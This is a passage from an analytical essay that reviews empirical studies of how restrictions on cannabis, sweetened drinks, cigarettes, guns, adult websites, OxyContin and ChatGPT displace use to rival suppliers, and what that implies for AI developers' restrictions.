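The 36% is a share of the receiving shops' sales, not a leakage rate. A leakage rate would be the share of purchases prevented inside Oregon by its ban that moved across the border, and nobody recorded how many purchases the ban prevented. The border counties also sold only about a tenth of Washington's cannabis, so the loss for shops near Portland was less than 4% of the state's total sales.

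The economists estimated how much of Washington's cannabis went to people from other states. In the early version of their paper, 11.9% of sales left Washington before Oregon's shops opened and 7.5% afterwards, with most of that 7.5% presumably going to Idaho, where cannabis was illegal. In the later version, they used a different method for the out-of-state customers who kept coming. They took the ten most recent Google reviewers of each shop and assumed that each reviewer lived where most of their other reviews were. By this estimate, cross-border shoppers paid up to 11.5% of Washington's cannabis taxes in the two months before Oregon's shops opened, and between 5% and 8% from 2014 to mid-2018.

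Ten reviewers per shop is a small sample, and people may not want to leave a public record of a trip that was illegal to complete. Still, the differences between borders are large. Judging by the reviews, and adjusting for population, people on the Idaho side visited legal shops 53% to 73% as often as locals did, compared with only 18% for Oregonians before legalisation. Hansen and colleagues think Oregonians went less often because they already had medical dispensaries, some legal home growing and a thriving illegal market. If that is right, leakage depends on what people can still get at home as well as on the distance to the border. The AI counterpart to supply at home is circumvention, because a user who can persuade a restricted model to help has less reason to look for another one.

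Oregon's opening shows leakage ending, whereas an AI restriction would start it, and the two may differ in speed and size. Oregonians in October 2015 already knew what to buy and only had to find a nearer shop, so it is unsurprising that sales across the river collapsed within days. Someone whose usual supplier has just turned them away may take months to find an alternative, or may never look for one. The drop in Washington's sales also does not count any Oregonians who kept shopping there out of habit or for products that Oregon's shops did not yet stock, such as edibles.

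Hao and Cowan (2020), in *The Cross-Border Spillover Effects of Recreational Marijuana Legalization*, studied neighbouring states with stricter laws after Colorado and Washington legalised cannabis. Arrests for possession rose sharply in those states' border counties compared with counties further inland. The increase was entirely among adults, which is consistent with the cannabis coming from legal shops, which were closed to minors. Policing may explain some of the increase, since a sheriff who expects more cannabis on the road may search more cars. But in surveys, people in neighbouring states also reported more use than people in states further away, so policing probably doesn't explain all of it. The survey data also suggest that the new shops increased total use and did not only take customers from local dealers. If anything, contamination would make the county comparison understate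 the effect, because people in the inland counties may have driven to Colorado too.

### How far people will go

Philadelphia's drinks tax is the best case for seeing leakage begin, because researchers had sales figures from both sides of the border before and after the tax started. Seiler and colleagues had weekly records from 1,227 stores between January 2015 and September 2018. The table shows their estimates of the changes, with totals calculated from the number of stores in each band.

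| Location of stores | Number of stores | Change per store (ounces a week) | Total change (million ounces a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Philadelphia | 357 | −56,193 | −20.1 |
| 0–2 miles outside | 106 | +63,650 | +6.7 |
| 2–4 miles outside | 140 | +18,364 | +2.6 |
| 4–6 miles outside | 149 | +8,640 | +1.3 |

City stores lost 20.1 million ounces a week and stores outside gained 10.6 million, a leakage rate of about 53%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain went to stores within two miles of the city line. The 22% net fall has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the true leakage rate could be well below half or close to 100%. The rate also covers only shops, and people who order a drink in a restaurant are unlikely to drive to the suburbs for it.

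Roberto and colleagues studied the same tax and got a leakage rate of 24%. They found that sweetened drink sales fell by 51% in the city, and Penn Medicine's *Philadelphia's Sweetened Drink Sales Drop 38 Percent After Beverage Tax* gives the net fall after cross-border shopping as 38%. Much of the disagreement comes from where the two teams looked. Roberto's team counted only the Pennsylvania postcodes next to the city, which left out New Jersey, just across the river, and stores more than about three miles away. They also covered fewer kinds of store. Any study that counts displaced use at only a few known suppliers can likewise miss purchases that moved elsewhere and count them as purchases that stopped.

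Leakage from the tax also ranged from roughly zero to roughly 100%, depending on whether the drink was worth a trip outside the city. For bottles of 20 ounces or less, sales in the city fell by 10% and did not rise outside. For larger packs, sales in the city fell by 53%, but the net fall after counting sales outside was only 24%. When Seiler and colleagues split the drinks by type, they found that the gain in soda sales outside the city offset all of the loss inside it, while for sweetened tea and coffee it offset only about a third.

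The people who avoided the tax seem to have been those who could most easily shop outside the city. Sales fell further in the richer parts of Philadelphia than in the poorer ones. Richer shoppers usually care less about price, but they are more likely to own a car or work outside the city, and so to pass an untaxed store anyway. About 64,500 people commute from Philadelphia to the six-mile belt around it. Mathematica's *Effects of Sweetened Beverage Taxes in Philadelphia and Oakland* found that residents were no more likely to shop outside the city after the tax than before, but those who already did so started buying more of their drinks on the same trips. Switching took them almost no extra effort. Somebody who already pays for two AI services is in much the same position when one of them refuses a request.

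Researchers have used differences in cigarette taxes between American states to study the same behaviour across the whole country. In *How Far to the Border?*, Lovenheim (2008) used a national survey of smokers to estimate how cigarette demand responds to the price in a person's own state. The average response was indistinguishable from zero, but it varied with the distance to a cheaper border. In estimates that removed the incentive to cross, higher prices did reduce smoking, though by proportionally less than the price rise. Between 13% and 25% of consumers bought their cigarettes in border localities. A 2007 working-paper version, which also covers tax-free purchases on Native American reservations, concludes that these sales raised total consumption modestly.

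The number of smokers who cross is much less clear. Lovenheim inferred crossing from how much people smoked at different distances from a border. Chiou and Muehlegger directly modelled smokers' choice of where to buy, and estimated that only 4% buy out of state. They also estimated that a smoker living near a border would travel 1.3 miles to a lower-tax area for a single pack. The two studies' estimates of how many smokers cross differ at least threefold, even though cigarettes are a legal product that states have taxed and surveyed for decades. This is a reason to be sceptical of any precise leakage rate for AI.

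Across these products, people will travel further when they gain more from the trip. They will go about a mile for one pack of cigarettes and up to six miles for a carload of soda. Idahoans, who had no legal cannabis at home, travelled much further. The first cannabis shop in the part of Oregon nearest Boise opened 84 miles from the city and did excellent business. Buying in bulk makes a long trip more worthwhile because it spreads one journey over many uses.

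People can get an open-weight model online without travelling, but like a trip across the border, setting one up takes a fixed amount of effort that is worthwhile only over many uses. The soda-pack results therefore fit the idea that people with a serious purpose look harder for an alternative than people with a casual one. There is also weak evidence from Philadelphia that less healthy purchases leaked more. Once cross-border shopping is counted, calories from drinks fell by only 16%, compared with 22% for the volume of taxed drinks. Sales of untaxed fruit juice explain part of the gap, and high-calorie drinks may have leaked more than low-calorie ones, but Seiler and colleagues could not distinguish either difference from chance.

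### Guns, where the outcome is harm

Soda bought across the border is about as bad for the buyer as soda bought locally. Guns are closer to the worry about AI, because the people who go to the most trouble to get them may intend to hurt someone, and because researchers can sometimes observe the resulting injuries.

When American police recover a gun at a crime scene, they can often trace it to the state where a dealer first sold it. *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight, 2013) used these traces to show that crime guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and more heavily between states near each other. *Firearm laws and illegal firearm flow between US states* (2020) found the same pattern. Each extra 1,000 kilometres between two states was associated with about 65% fewer transfers, and states that shared a border had about two and a half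 times as many transfers as states that didn't. Distance still matters for guns, but over hundreds of miles rather than five or ten, because a gun is small, valuable and lasts for years, which makes a long drive worthwhile.

Traces show where guns came from, but not how many crimes would have happened anyway with a different gun. The "someone else will supply it" argument depends on that number. *Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) gets closer to an answer by studying murders in Mexico. In 1994 the United States banned the sale of many military-style rifles under a law that set the ban to lapse after ten years, in September 2004. Because the date was fixed in advance, a sudden change in Mexican violence could not have caused the lapse. California kept its own ban, but Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. After the federal ban lapsed, Mexican towns near the Texan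 border were suddenly close to a legal supply of these rifles, while towns near the Californian border were not.

The researchers compared how homicides changed between 2002 and 2006 in Mexican municipalities at different distances from the border crossings. Homicides rose by 60% more in municipalities at the crossings into Texas, Arizona and New Mexico than in those 100 miles away. That amounts to at least 238 extra deaths a year within 100 miles of the border. The increase appeared within three months of the ban's end. The Mexican army also seized more rifles in the affected places, but not more handguns, which were not the focus of the ban. The result held when the researchers accounted for drug seizures, incomes and the intensity of law enforcement on both sides of the border.

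One weakness of the study is its small comparison group, since only three of the municipalities directly on the border faced California, against 35 that faced the other states. Another is that Mexico's drug war was changing quickly, although the study stops in 2006 to avoid the military campaign that began that December. Any rifles that went from Arizona to towns opposite California would probably have made the difference look smaller than it was.

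If the finding is sound, it is evidence against perfect substitution. Drug cartels have money, smuggling routes and a strong motive to find other suppliers, and Dube and colleagues point out that they could in principle have bought their rifles elsewhere before 2004. Some crime guns in Mexico did come from Central America. If those sources had fully replaced the American ones, ending the ban would have changed nothing. Instead it seems to have caused hundreds of deaths, which means that the ban had limited what cartels could get, even though they are the kind of buyer often assumed to be undeterrable.

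The same study also contains evidence for the other side, because homicides in northern Mexico did not fall when the ban began in 1994. Dube and colleagues give a political explanation. In the early 1990s one party still controlled most of the country, and its local officials kept the peace by taking bribes from particular cartels and leaving them alone. They argue that the number of rifles made little difference until competitive elections broke up those arrangements. They show that the increase in homicides after 2004 was largest where local elections had become more competitive, especially where there was a lot of drug trafficking. This explanation is plausible, but they also allow that introducing a ban and ending one may have different effects. Guns already in circulation, for example, still work after a ban. A developer that introduces a restriction is in the position of the United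 States in 1994, and a model that people have already downloaded also keeps working.

Politics also affects the harm ratio. The same kind of rifle did far more damage in politically contested towns than in quiet ones, a difference that sales figures would not have shown.

### Effects that border studies miss

Border studies show that some buyers cross, that many usually don't, and that the number depends heavily on how burdensome the trip is and how much buyers gain from it. They are much less informative about slow changes. The cannabis estimate rests on about eight weeks either side of one date. Philadelphia's data run for 21 months after the tax, and after the first four months neither the loss in the city nor the gain outside showed any trend, which is somewhat reassuring. But 21 months is too short to show whether a generation grows up drinking less soda, or whether supermarkets build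 their next branches outside the city limits.

Effects far from the border are even harder to measure, and more data would not help much. These designs all subtract the change in the comparison group, so they miss an effect that reaches both groups. If Oregon's new shops had lowered the price of cannabis throughout the region, they would have changed sales in Washington's interior too, and the method would have subtracted that change. A border study would also miss the fuel-price leakage in the climate models, because it spreads through world markets without anyone crossing a border.

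Suppliers also react. Stores just outside Philadelphia kept their prices almost unchanged even as their sales jumped. But one drugstore chain inside the city passed on less than a quarter of the tax, and its sales of taxed drinks rose by about 75% while most of its competitors' fell. Seiler and colleagues could see this because they had separate figures for each chain. Citywide totals would hide a supplier that exploits a restriction from inside the restricted area, and the restriction would only look weaker.

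Suppliers can also move, and neighbouring governments can change their laws. In March 2016 a cannabis shop opened in Huntington, Oregon, a town of 440 people within reach of Boise, Idaho. Sales per person in its county were more than eight times those in the Portland area. Many towns in rural eastern Oregon had voted against legalisation and at first banned the shops, but some changed their minds once they saw how much tax revenue they were giving up. The town of Ontario, which is nearer to Boise, now has several. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this could become a "race to legalize", in which each place relaxes its law to collect money from its neighbours' residents or to win back money from its own. Their evidence is partly anecdotal and comes from a handful of small towns, and their statistical method does not measure such a race. But it illustrates what critics of AI restrictions fear,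 that when one jurisdiction refuses customers, its neighbours will loosen their own rules to serve them.

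## Online services restricted by law in some places only

In the border studies, distance stopped many buyers from shopping across the border, but an internet user can reach an unrestricted website in seconds. If distance were the only thing limiting leakage, leakage online would be close to 100%. Economists can check this using American laws on pornography.

### Age checks on adult websites

Since January 2023, laws in 25 US states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are at least 18, for example by asking for a government ID. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of those states. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, belong to a Czech company and ignored the laws because they are hard for a state to enforce abroad. A Texan who found Pornhub blocked could switch to XVideos or keep using Pornhub through a virtual private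 network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracks these choices in the browsing records of 554,866 computers and phones from 2022 to 2024. The records come from Comscore, a company that compensates people, often with free software, for letting it track what they do online. Comscore assigns each device to the place where its owner lives, whatever location the internet connection shows. A Texan using a VPN still counts as a Texan, so the economists could distinguish people who got round the block from people who left the site.

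Pornhub shut down in different states at different times, so Brown and colleagues could use a staggered version of difference-in-differences. For each of 15 states, they took the 16 weeks before the shutdown and the eight weeks after it, and compared the change in browsing with the change in states where Pornhub was still open. For Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open and checked ages, they used the date the law took effect. They then pooled the 15 comparisons. A Texan who moves to XVideos is still in Texas, so displaced use doesn't inflate the comparison group and cause the double counting that occurs in border studies.

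Before the shutdowns, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. The average is low because about two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. The table shows how that time had changed by the second month.

| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Per 100 hours, rounded | Share of restricted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already at sites that never complied | 2.29 | 50 | – |
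| Continued at restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that never complied | 0.49 | 10 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 10 | 21% |

The VPN figure is inferred, because Comscore doesn't record whether a device is using a VPN. The economists counted all remaining time at restricted sites as circumvention. This includes time spent by people who only saw Pornhub's closure notice and by people who proved their age at a smaller site that allowed it. Brown and colleagues think both groups are small.

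### The leakage rate

Half of the hundred hours were at sites that restricted nothing, so they don't belong in the break-even condition. Of the 50 hours that the laws restricted, 60% continued by circumvention, 20% moved and 20% stopped. The restricted sites therefore lost 20 hours and their rivals gained 10, which gives a leakage rate of 50% and a break-even harm ratio of 2. On these figures, the laws reduced harm if an hour at XVideos or XNXX is less than twice as harmful as an hour at Pornhub. If the two are equally harmful, the laws removed a fifth of the harm from the restricted sites.

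Nobody has measured the harm ratio, and Brown and colleagues make no claim about it. Pornhub had deleted its unverified videos in 2020, so its rivals may well carry more abusive material. But if the aim is to keep children from seeing any pornography, it matters less which site they see it on. In this panel, almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues detected no shift towards the more than 200,000 smaller sites they also tracked, although critics of the laws had warned that users would move to more dangerous parts of the internet.

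The leakage rate is close to the 53% implied by Seiler and colleagues' figures for Philadelphia's drinks tax, even though nobody had to drive anywhere. Both estimates are too rough to conclude much from the similarity, but leakage clearly did not jump to 100% when the need to travel disappeared. The ease of the internet shows up instead in the circumvention figure, since most of the restricted use never left the restricted sites. Of the use that did leave, half ended, although an almost identical free site was a few keystrokes away.

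Before any state restrictions, the non-compliant sites already had 49% of the time that people spent on the top 25 sites. Their share after the shutdowns was about 66%, and looking at that figure alone would have made the effect seem much worse.

The 50% leakage estimate is imprecise. The estimated fall in time across all adult sites could be off by about 40% in either direction, and if the same is true for the top 25, leakage could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Some of the time that seems to have stopped may also have moved to platforms the study didn't count as adult sites. Use of TikTok and Reddit appears to have risen, though these estimates are also imprecise. The combined change at those two and X was less than half of the time lost from adult sites. If that change was all displaced pornography use, the leakage rate could be as high as 75%, and the break-even harm ratio as low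 as 1.3.

Comscore also can't track private browsing windows, which many people presumably use to visit pornography sites. A private window doesn't hide the user's location, so it doesn't help them get past the block, and the panel showed no increase in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises privacy. Brown and colleagues conclude that the gap makes their sample less typical but probably doesn't bias the comparison between states. The sample is also untypical in that desktop and laptop computers make up 87% of it, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices.

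A bigger gap is that the panel includes only adults, while the laws are aimed at minors. The indirect evidence about teenagers is contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without.

Eight weeks is also a short time to judge a permanent law. Within those weeks there is no sign that people were gradually returning to adult sites. Total time on the sites was down by 0.21 minutes a week in the first month and by 0.50 in the second, although the first month's fall looks smaller because it includes the week of the shutdown. A study of Google searches over a longer period, by a policy research group called the Phoenix Center, found that extra searches for VPNs lasted about 20 weeks, while extra searches for "free porn" showed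 no sign of fading. The end of the extra VPN searches is hard to interpret, because people stop searching for a VPN both when they give up and when they have installed one.

VPNs get around Pornhub's block because it depends on the user's location. Most AI refusals are the same everywhere, so users can't avoid them by appearing to be somewhere else. To apply the pornography figures to AI, we would need to know what the VPN users would have done without VPNs. The leakage rate would have been 20% if they had all given up, and 80% if they had all moved to other sites, giving break-even harm ratios of 5 and 1.25 respectively. People who will set up a VPN to reach a particular site are probably keener than the average user, so the upper part of the range of leakage rates seems more likely to me.

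Brown and colleagues mention a proposal for a phone or computer to confirm its owner's age whenever someone uses it to try to open an adult site. A VPN would not get around that check, but people could still reach sites that ignore the law.

Restrictions can also spread beyond the places that require them. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-verification services on more than 500 websites in New York, which has no law requiring them, and concluded that most of these sites were applying rules from other states. This spillover is the opposite of leakage. However, the researchers also found that compliance among adult sites was low overall.

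### Why search data give no leakage rate

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws using Google searches. It compared each state with a law to a synthetic control, a blend of other states that matched the state's earlier search trends. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and those for VPNs by 23.6%.

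The 48.1% rise is a percentage of XVideos searches, and the 51% fall is a percentage of Pornhub searches. Dividing one by the other gives 94%, but that is the leakage rate only if both sites started with the same number of searches. Suppose people in a state had been searching for Pornhub 1,000 times a week, so that a 51% fall removes 510 searches. If they had also been searching for XVideos 1,000 times a week, a 48.1% rise adds 481 searches and replaces nearly all of the loss. If they had been searching for XVideos only 300 times a week, the same percentage rise adds 144 searches and replaces 28% of the loss.

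Google's public data can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they contain no counts. The study's 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, explains that Google scores each term from 0 to 100, with 100 marking that term's own busiest week. A Pornhub point can therefore stand for a very different number of searches than an XVideos point. In the first month Pornhub lost 139.7 points and XVideos gained 137, but these similar figures don't show that XVideos gained about as many searches as Pornhub lost.

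The VPN figure uses a third base, searches, which is even further from a count of use than the other two. One search may lead to years of circumvention or to none. Google also infers location from the internet connection, so a Texan who has already switched on a VPN may disappear from the Texas figures. The 51% fall therefore combines people who moved to another service, people who stopped, and people who only seem to have left because a VPN hides their location.

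The search study is good evidence about the direction of the effect. Lang and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and the results held up across 3,200 estimates made with different methods. Their figure for Pornhub is close to the 54% fall in viewing time that Brown and colleagues found. The two studies differ more on XVideos, where viewing time rose by only about 33%. This difference may arise because newcomers search for a site by name, while regular visitors go straight to it.

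### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Governments have also restricted AI services in some places. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, over privacy concerns. It lifted the block later that month after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for the effect on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, they reported that the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. That chance averaged only 2.4%. The paper describes the result more broadly, as a fall of around 50% in Italian developers' output, but wider measures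 of those users' activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for other users.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. This time they found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, although those developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix.

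Neither paper measures leakage. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the ban, but the papers don't count how many people turned to it. We would expect little or no change in output if developers had all switched to another tool, if they had all got round the ban, or if they had hardly needed ChatGPT.

The evidence of circumvention is better. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, and the increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that disguises a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

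OpenAI itself bars users in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise abstracts that scientists had polished with ChatGPT, partly from telltale words such as "delve". They ran it on preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal publishes them. By August 2023 about 12.6% showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the barred countries than elsewhere. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public at the end of that month, so most of these scientists were probably using ChatGPT itself.

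Bao and colleagues call the restriction ineffective, which goes a little further than their evidence. Chinese scientists might have used OpenAI's tool even more if the company had let them, and scientists who write in a second language have more use for a tool that polishes their writing. To allow for the language difference, Bao and colleagues compared barred and permitted Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the barred ones. But China produced more than 80% of the preprints from barred countries, so the result may partly reflect something particular to China. The study is still good evidence that people will go to some trouble to keep using a restricted AI model when no comparable rival is available.

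### State AI laws as possible experiments

Several American states now restrict AI in mental health care. Utah's rules on mental health chatbots took effect in May 2025, Nevada's ban on AI products that offer mental health care followed in July, and Illinois enacted a ban on AI therapy in August. These laws are useful for the same reasons as the pornography laws: they were introduced at different times, and companies have responded to them differently.

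Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that Ash, an app advertised as the first AI designed for therapy, had stopped letting people in Illinois set up a profile. Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, stayed open there. Its website had called the panda an "empathetic AI counselor" and then changed this to "chatbot for self care", according to *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025). If a product can stay on the market under a new description, its users don't need to go elsewhere.

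Many of the state laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers don't market as therapy. Ash complained to its Illinois users that the law had left "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm. In the University of Illinois' *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*, Gerke, a law scholar, also points out that patients can still turn to ChatGPT. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) makes the same point about states that regulate only what clinicians do. All three sources describe how users could switch to general chatbots, but none counts how many have done so. No published study appears to have measured displacement from the Illinois law or any other state AI law.

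Such a study would be harder to do than the one on pornography, because people use ChatGPT for many purposes and a record of a visit doesn't show which one. Suppose 20,000 people in Illinois had used Ash and half of them switched to ChatGPT. If a million people in the state already used ChatGPT, the switch would add at most 1% to that number, and probably less, since many of the Ash users would already have been using ChatGPT. Browsing records of the kind Comscore sells would probably miss the change. A researcher would have to follow individual Ash users, or persuade OpenAI to share how often people in each state discuss their mental health with ChatGPT.

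The harm ratio is just as uncertain. Shastri describes a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College, in which users had meaningfully milder symptoms after eight weeks than non-users. But a human monitored every conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful, which is not how commercial apps work. An app like Ash might only be better than ChatGPT at sounding like a therapist. If it is also safer for someone in distress, even moderate leakage could cancel the law's benefit.

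## Restrictions that bind one company and not its rivals

An AI developer's own rules cover its products rather than a place, and every customer can also use a rival's products. State laws seldom work this way, but restrictions on single companies often do. Researchers have studied what customers did after Pornhub deleted most of its videos, after the maker of OxyContin made its pills harder to abuse, after British regulators raised capital requirements for some banks but not others, and after Reddit shut down two large communities.

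These studies had no unaffected customers nearby, so each needed some other comparison. Much of the doubt about the results concerns how good that comparison was.

### Pornhub's deleted videos

In December 2020 the New York Times reported that Pornhub was hosting videos of minors and of people who had not consented. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the site, and Pornhub deleted every video that did not come from a verified user. Axios' *Pornhub's video purge poses a legal riddle* (2020) described a removal of a size rarely seen on the web. Pornhub's library shrank from 13.8 million videos to 2.9 million in a week. The rival sites XVideos and XNXX kept about 9.7 million and 8.8 million videos.

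Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, measured where the visitors went, using daily visits to 48 adult video sites in the United States and seven European countries. They compared these with visits to about 300 news, social media and entertainment sites, which share the seasonal swings in internet use but were unlikely to be affected by the deletion of pornography. Visits to the sites of MindGeek, Pornhub's owner, fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits rose by 10% at mainstream rivals and by 55% at fringe sites, which mostly show pirated videos and are often malicious.

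These growth rates don't show how the lost visits divided between the two groups, because the fringe sites were much smaller to begin with. In slides from January 2025, Madio and colleagues report that MindGeek lost 25 to 28 million visits a day and fringe sites gained 6 to 7 million, so the fringe sites absorbed about a quarter of the loss.

The mainstream share is much less certain. The slides give a mainstream gain of 27 to 43 million visits, more than MindGeek lost. That range fits two versions of the regression, in which mainstream visits grow by roughly 40% and 60% in six months from a base of about 70 million a day. A third version gives growth of only about 6%, closer to the working paper's 10%. From the same base, 10% growth is 7 million visits a day, or another quarter of the loss. Mainstream sites would then have gained about as many visits as fringe sites did by growing 55%, and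 the leakage rate would be about 50%. With the larger figures, it would be at least 100%.

Rivals gained more visits than MindGeek lost, so displacement can't explain the whole gain unless people made more visits than before. They may have, since someone looking for a deleted video might open three sites to find it. Rivals may also have been growing for other reasons, and the estimated effect of the purge includes any growth after December 2020 that neither earlier trends nor the comparison sites explain. The sudden fall at MindGeek is easier to attribute to the purge, although some visitors may have left because of the scandal rather than the missing videos.

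Whichever version is right, MindGeek lost its visitors almost at once, but its rivals grew by only 1.3% to 1.4% a week. A study that ended after eight weeks, as Brown and colleagues' study of age checks did, would have recorded well under half of the eventual gain. Madio and colleagues think the delay arose because people who had been going straight to Pornhub now had to find other sites through search engines and aggregators, which list videos from many places. MindGeek responded by filing more copyright complaints to get search engines to drop its rivals' pages.

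The deleted videos don't seem to have moved to rival sites with the viewers. XVideos had 9.75 million videos both just before the purge and six months later, and XNXX's library shrank slightly. For someone who appeared in a deleted video without consent, whether it was reposted may matter more than the number of visits. Copies could still have spread to the fringe sites, whose libraries Madio and colleagues did not count.

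Nobody has measured the harm ratio. XVideos and XNXX still accepted unverified videos, so a visit to either was perhaps about as harmful as a visit to Pornhub before the purge, and a visit to a fringe site was probably worse. But the break-even condition leaves out the benefit from the 59% of visits that stayed at MindGeek and became safer. Suppose 100 visits had each caused one unit of harm, and the 41 that left all went to sites 1.5 times as harmful. Those 41 visits now cause 61.5 units. Total harm still falls if the purge cut the harm from each remaining visit by more than about a third. Whether it did depends on what the remaining visitors had been watching, since the purge hardly changed anything for those who had never watched unverified videos.

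An AI developer that refuses one kind of request is in a similar position, because it keeps most of its users and can make their use safer. It may also lose harmless use if some people respond to one refusal by taking all their work elsewhere.

In 2024 XNXX, one of Pornhub's rivals, became a "very large online platform" under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a status that brings stricter duties. Madio and colleagues attribute the change in status to the visitors XNXX had gained from Pornhub.

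### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People could crush the pills to snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with pills that turned gummy when crushed, without changing the price or giving public notice. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Heroin, which has similar effects, was by then cheap and easy to buy in much of the United States.

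The new pill reached every state at the same time, so Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by their earlier rates of OxyContin misuse, since the pill would matter most where misuse was common. In a national survey covering 2004 to 2009, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Before 2010, this share had almost no relation to a state's heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose fastest where misuse had been most common.

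By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a 0.8-point fall in misuse. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 3.1 heroin deaths a year for every thousand people who stopped misusing OxyContin because of the new pill. The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill. This estimate extrapolates to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

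Researchers could study an AI restriction the same way, by comparing places or professions where many people had used the restricted model with those where few had.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) relied more on timing. They tested every month from 2009 to 2011 and found that the national trend in heroin deaths most likely changed in September 2010, one month after the switch. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped growing in August. Seven other opioids showed no comparable downturn that quarter, which makes a general crackdown on painkillers a less likely cause.

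They also sorted states into four groups by whether they had been above or below the median in oxycodone shipments and in heroin deaths. After the switch, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined grew more slowly in every group except the one where both oxycodone and heroin had been common. Evans and colleagues use heroin deaths as a proxy for how easy heroin was to find, so the result suggests that the same restriction can save lives where the dangerous alternative is scarce but fail where it is plentiful.

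### How much more dangerous was heroin?

Both teams found no net change in national overdose deaths over the first few years. If that is right, the leakage rate multiplied by the harm ratio was about 1. If half of the lost OxyContin misuse moved to heroin, heroin must have been about twice as deadly per user, or ten times as deadly if only a tenth moved. The harm ratio was well above 1 unless nearly everyone switched.

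The evidence on how many people switched is poor. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, in which a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had given up drugs. But people in treatment are likely to be heavier users than most. Evans and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people who had used painkillers recreationally in the past year had ever used heroin. Death records can't show how many people switched, because a few switchers at high risk can produce the same number of deaths as many at lower risk. Admissions to treatment for heroin rose by about thirty for each extra death, which suggests that there were many new heroin users.

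The estimate of no net change is also uncertain, because Alpert and colleagues' figures for total deaths are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Death certificates often list several drugs, and a fifth to a quarter of overdose death certificates don't specify any drug.

Other critics doubt that the new pill caused the move to heroin. Heroin use had begun to rise before 2010, although that doesn't explain why deaths accelerated suddenly that year. Florida was closing its "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids to almost anyone, at about the same time. Alpert and colleagues got a similar result after leaving out Florida, and a slightly smaller one after also leaving out Kentucky and West Virginia, where many of Florida's pills were reputed to go. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, lists both the new pill and efforts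 to reduce prescribing as possible reasons why people turned to illegal drugs. Lower prescribing probably contributed, but the new pill better fits the abrupt timing and the specific link to OxyContin. In Alpert and colleagues' analysis, earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths.

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 to check whether three years was too short a time to judge. They found no sign of delayed benefits, which Alpert told the American Economic Association might appear if the new pill prevented people from becoming addicted in the first place. First-time admissions for heroin treatment rose in the states most exposed to the change, and so did total overdose deaths. A state one standard deviation above average in earlier OxyContin misuse had 4.7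 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 than it would otherwise have had.

Powell and Pacula's explanation is that new customers made the illegal market larger, and suppliers responded by mixing in fentanyl, a cheaper and much stronger opioid. Some of it ended up in cocaine. On this account, the rival's harm per use in the break-even condition rose, including for existing customers such as cocaine users who may never have taken OxyContin. This is less certain than the finding for the first three years, because fentanyl could have reached the same states for other reasons. But if they are right, a harm ratio measured in 2011 would have been far too low by 2017.

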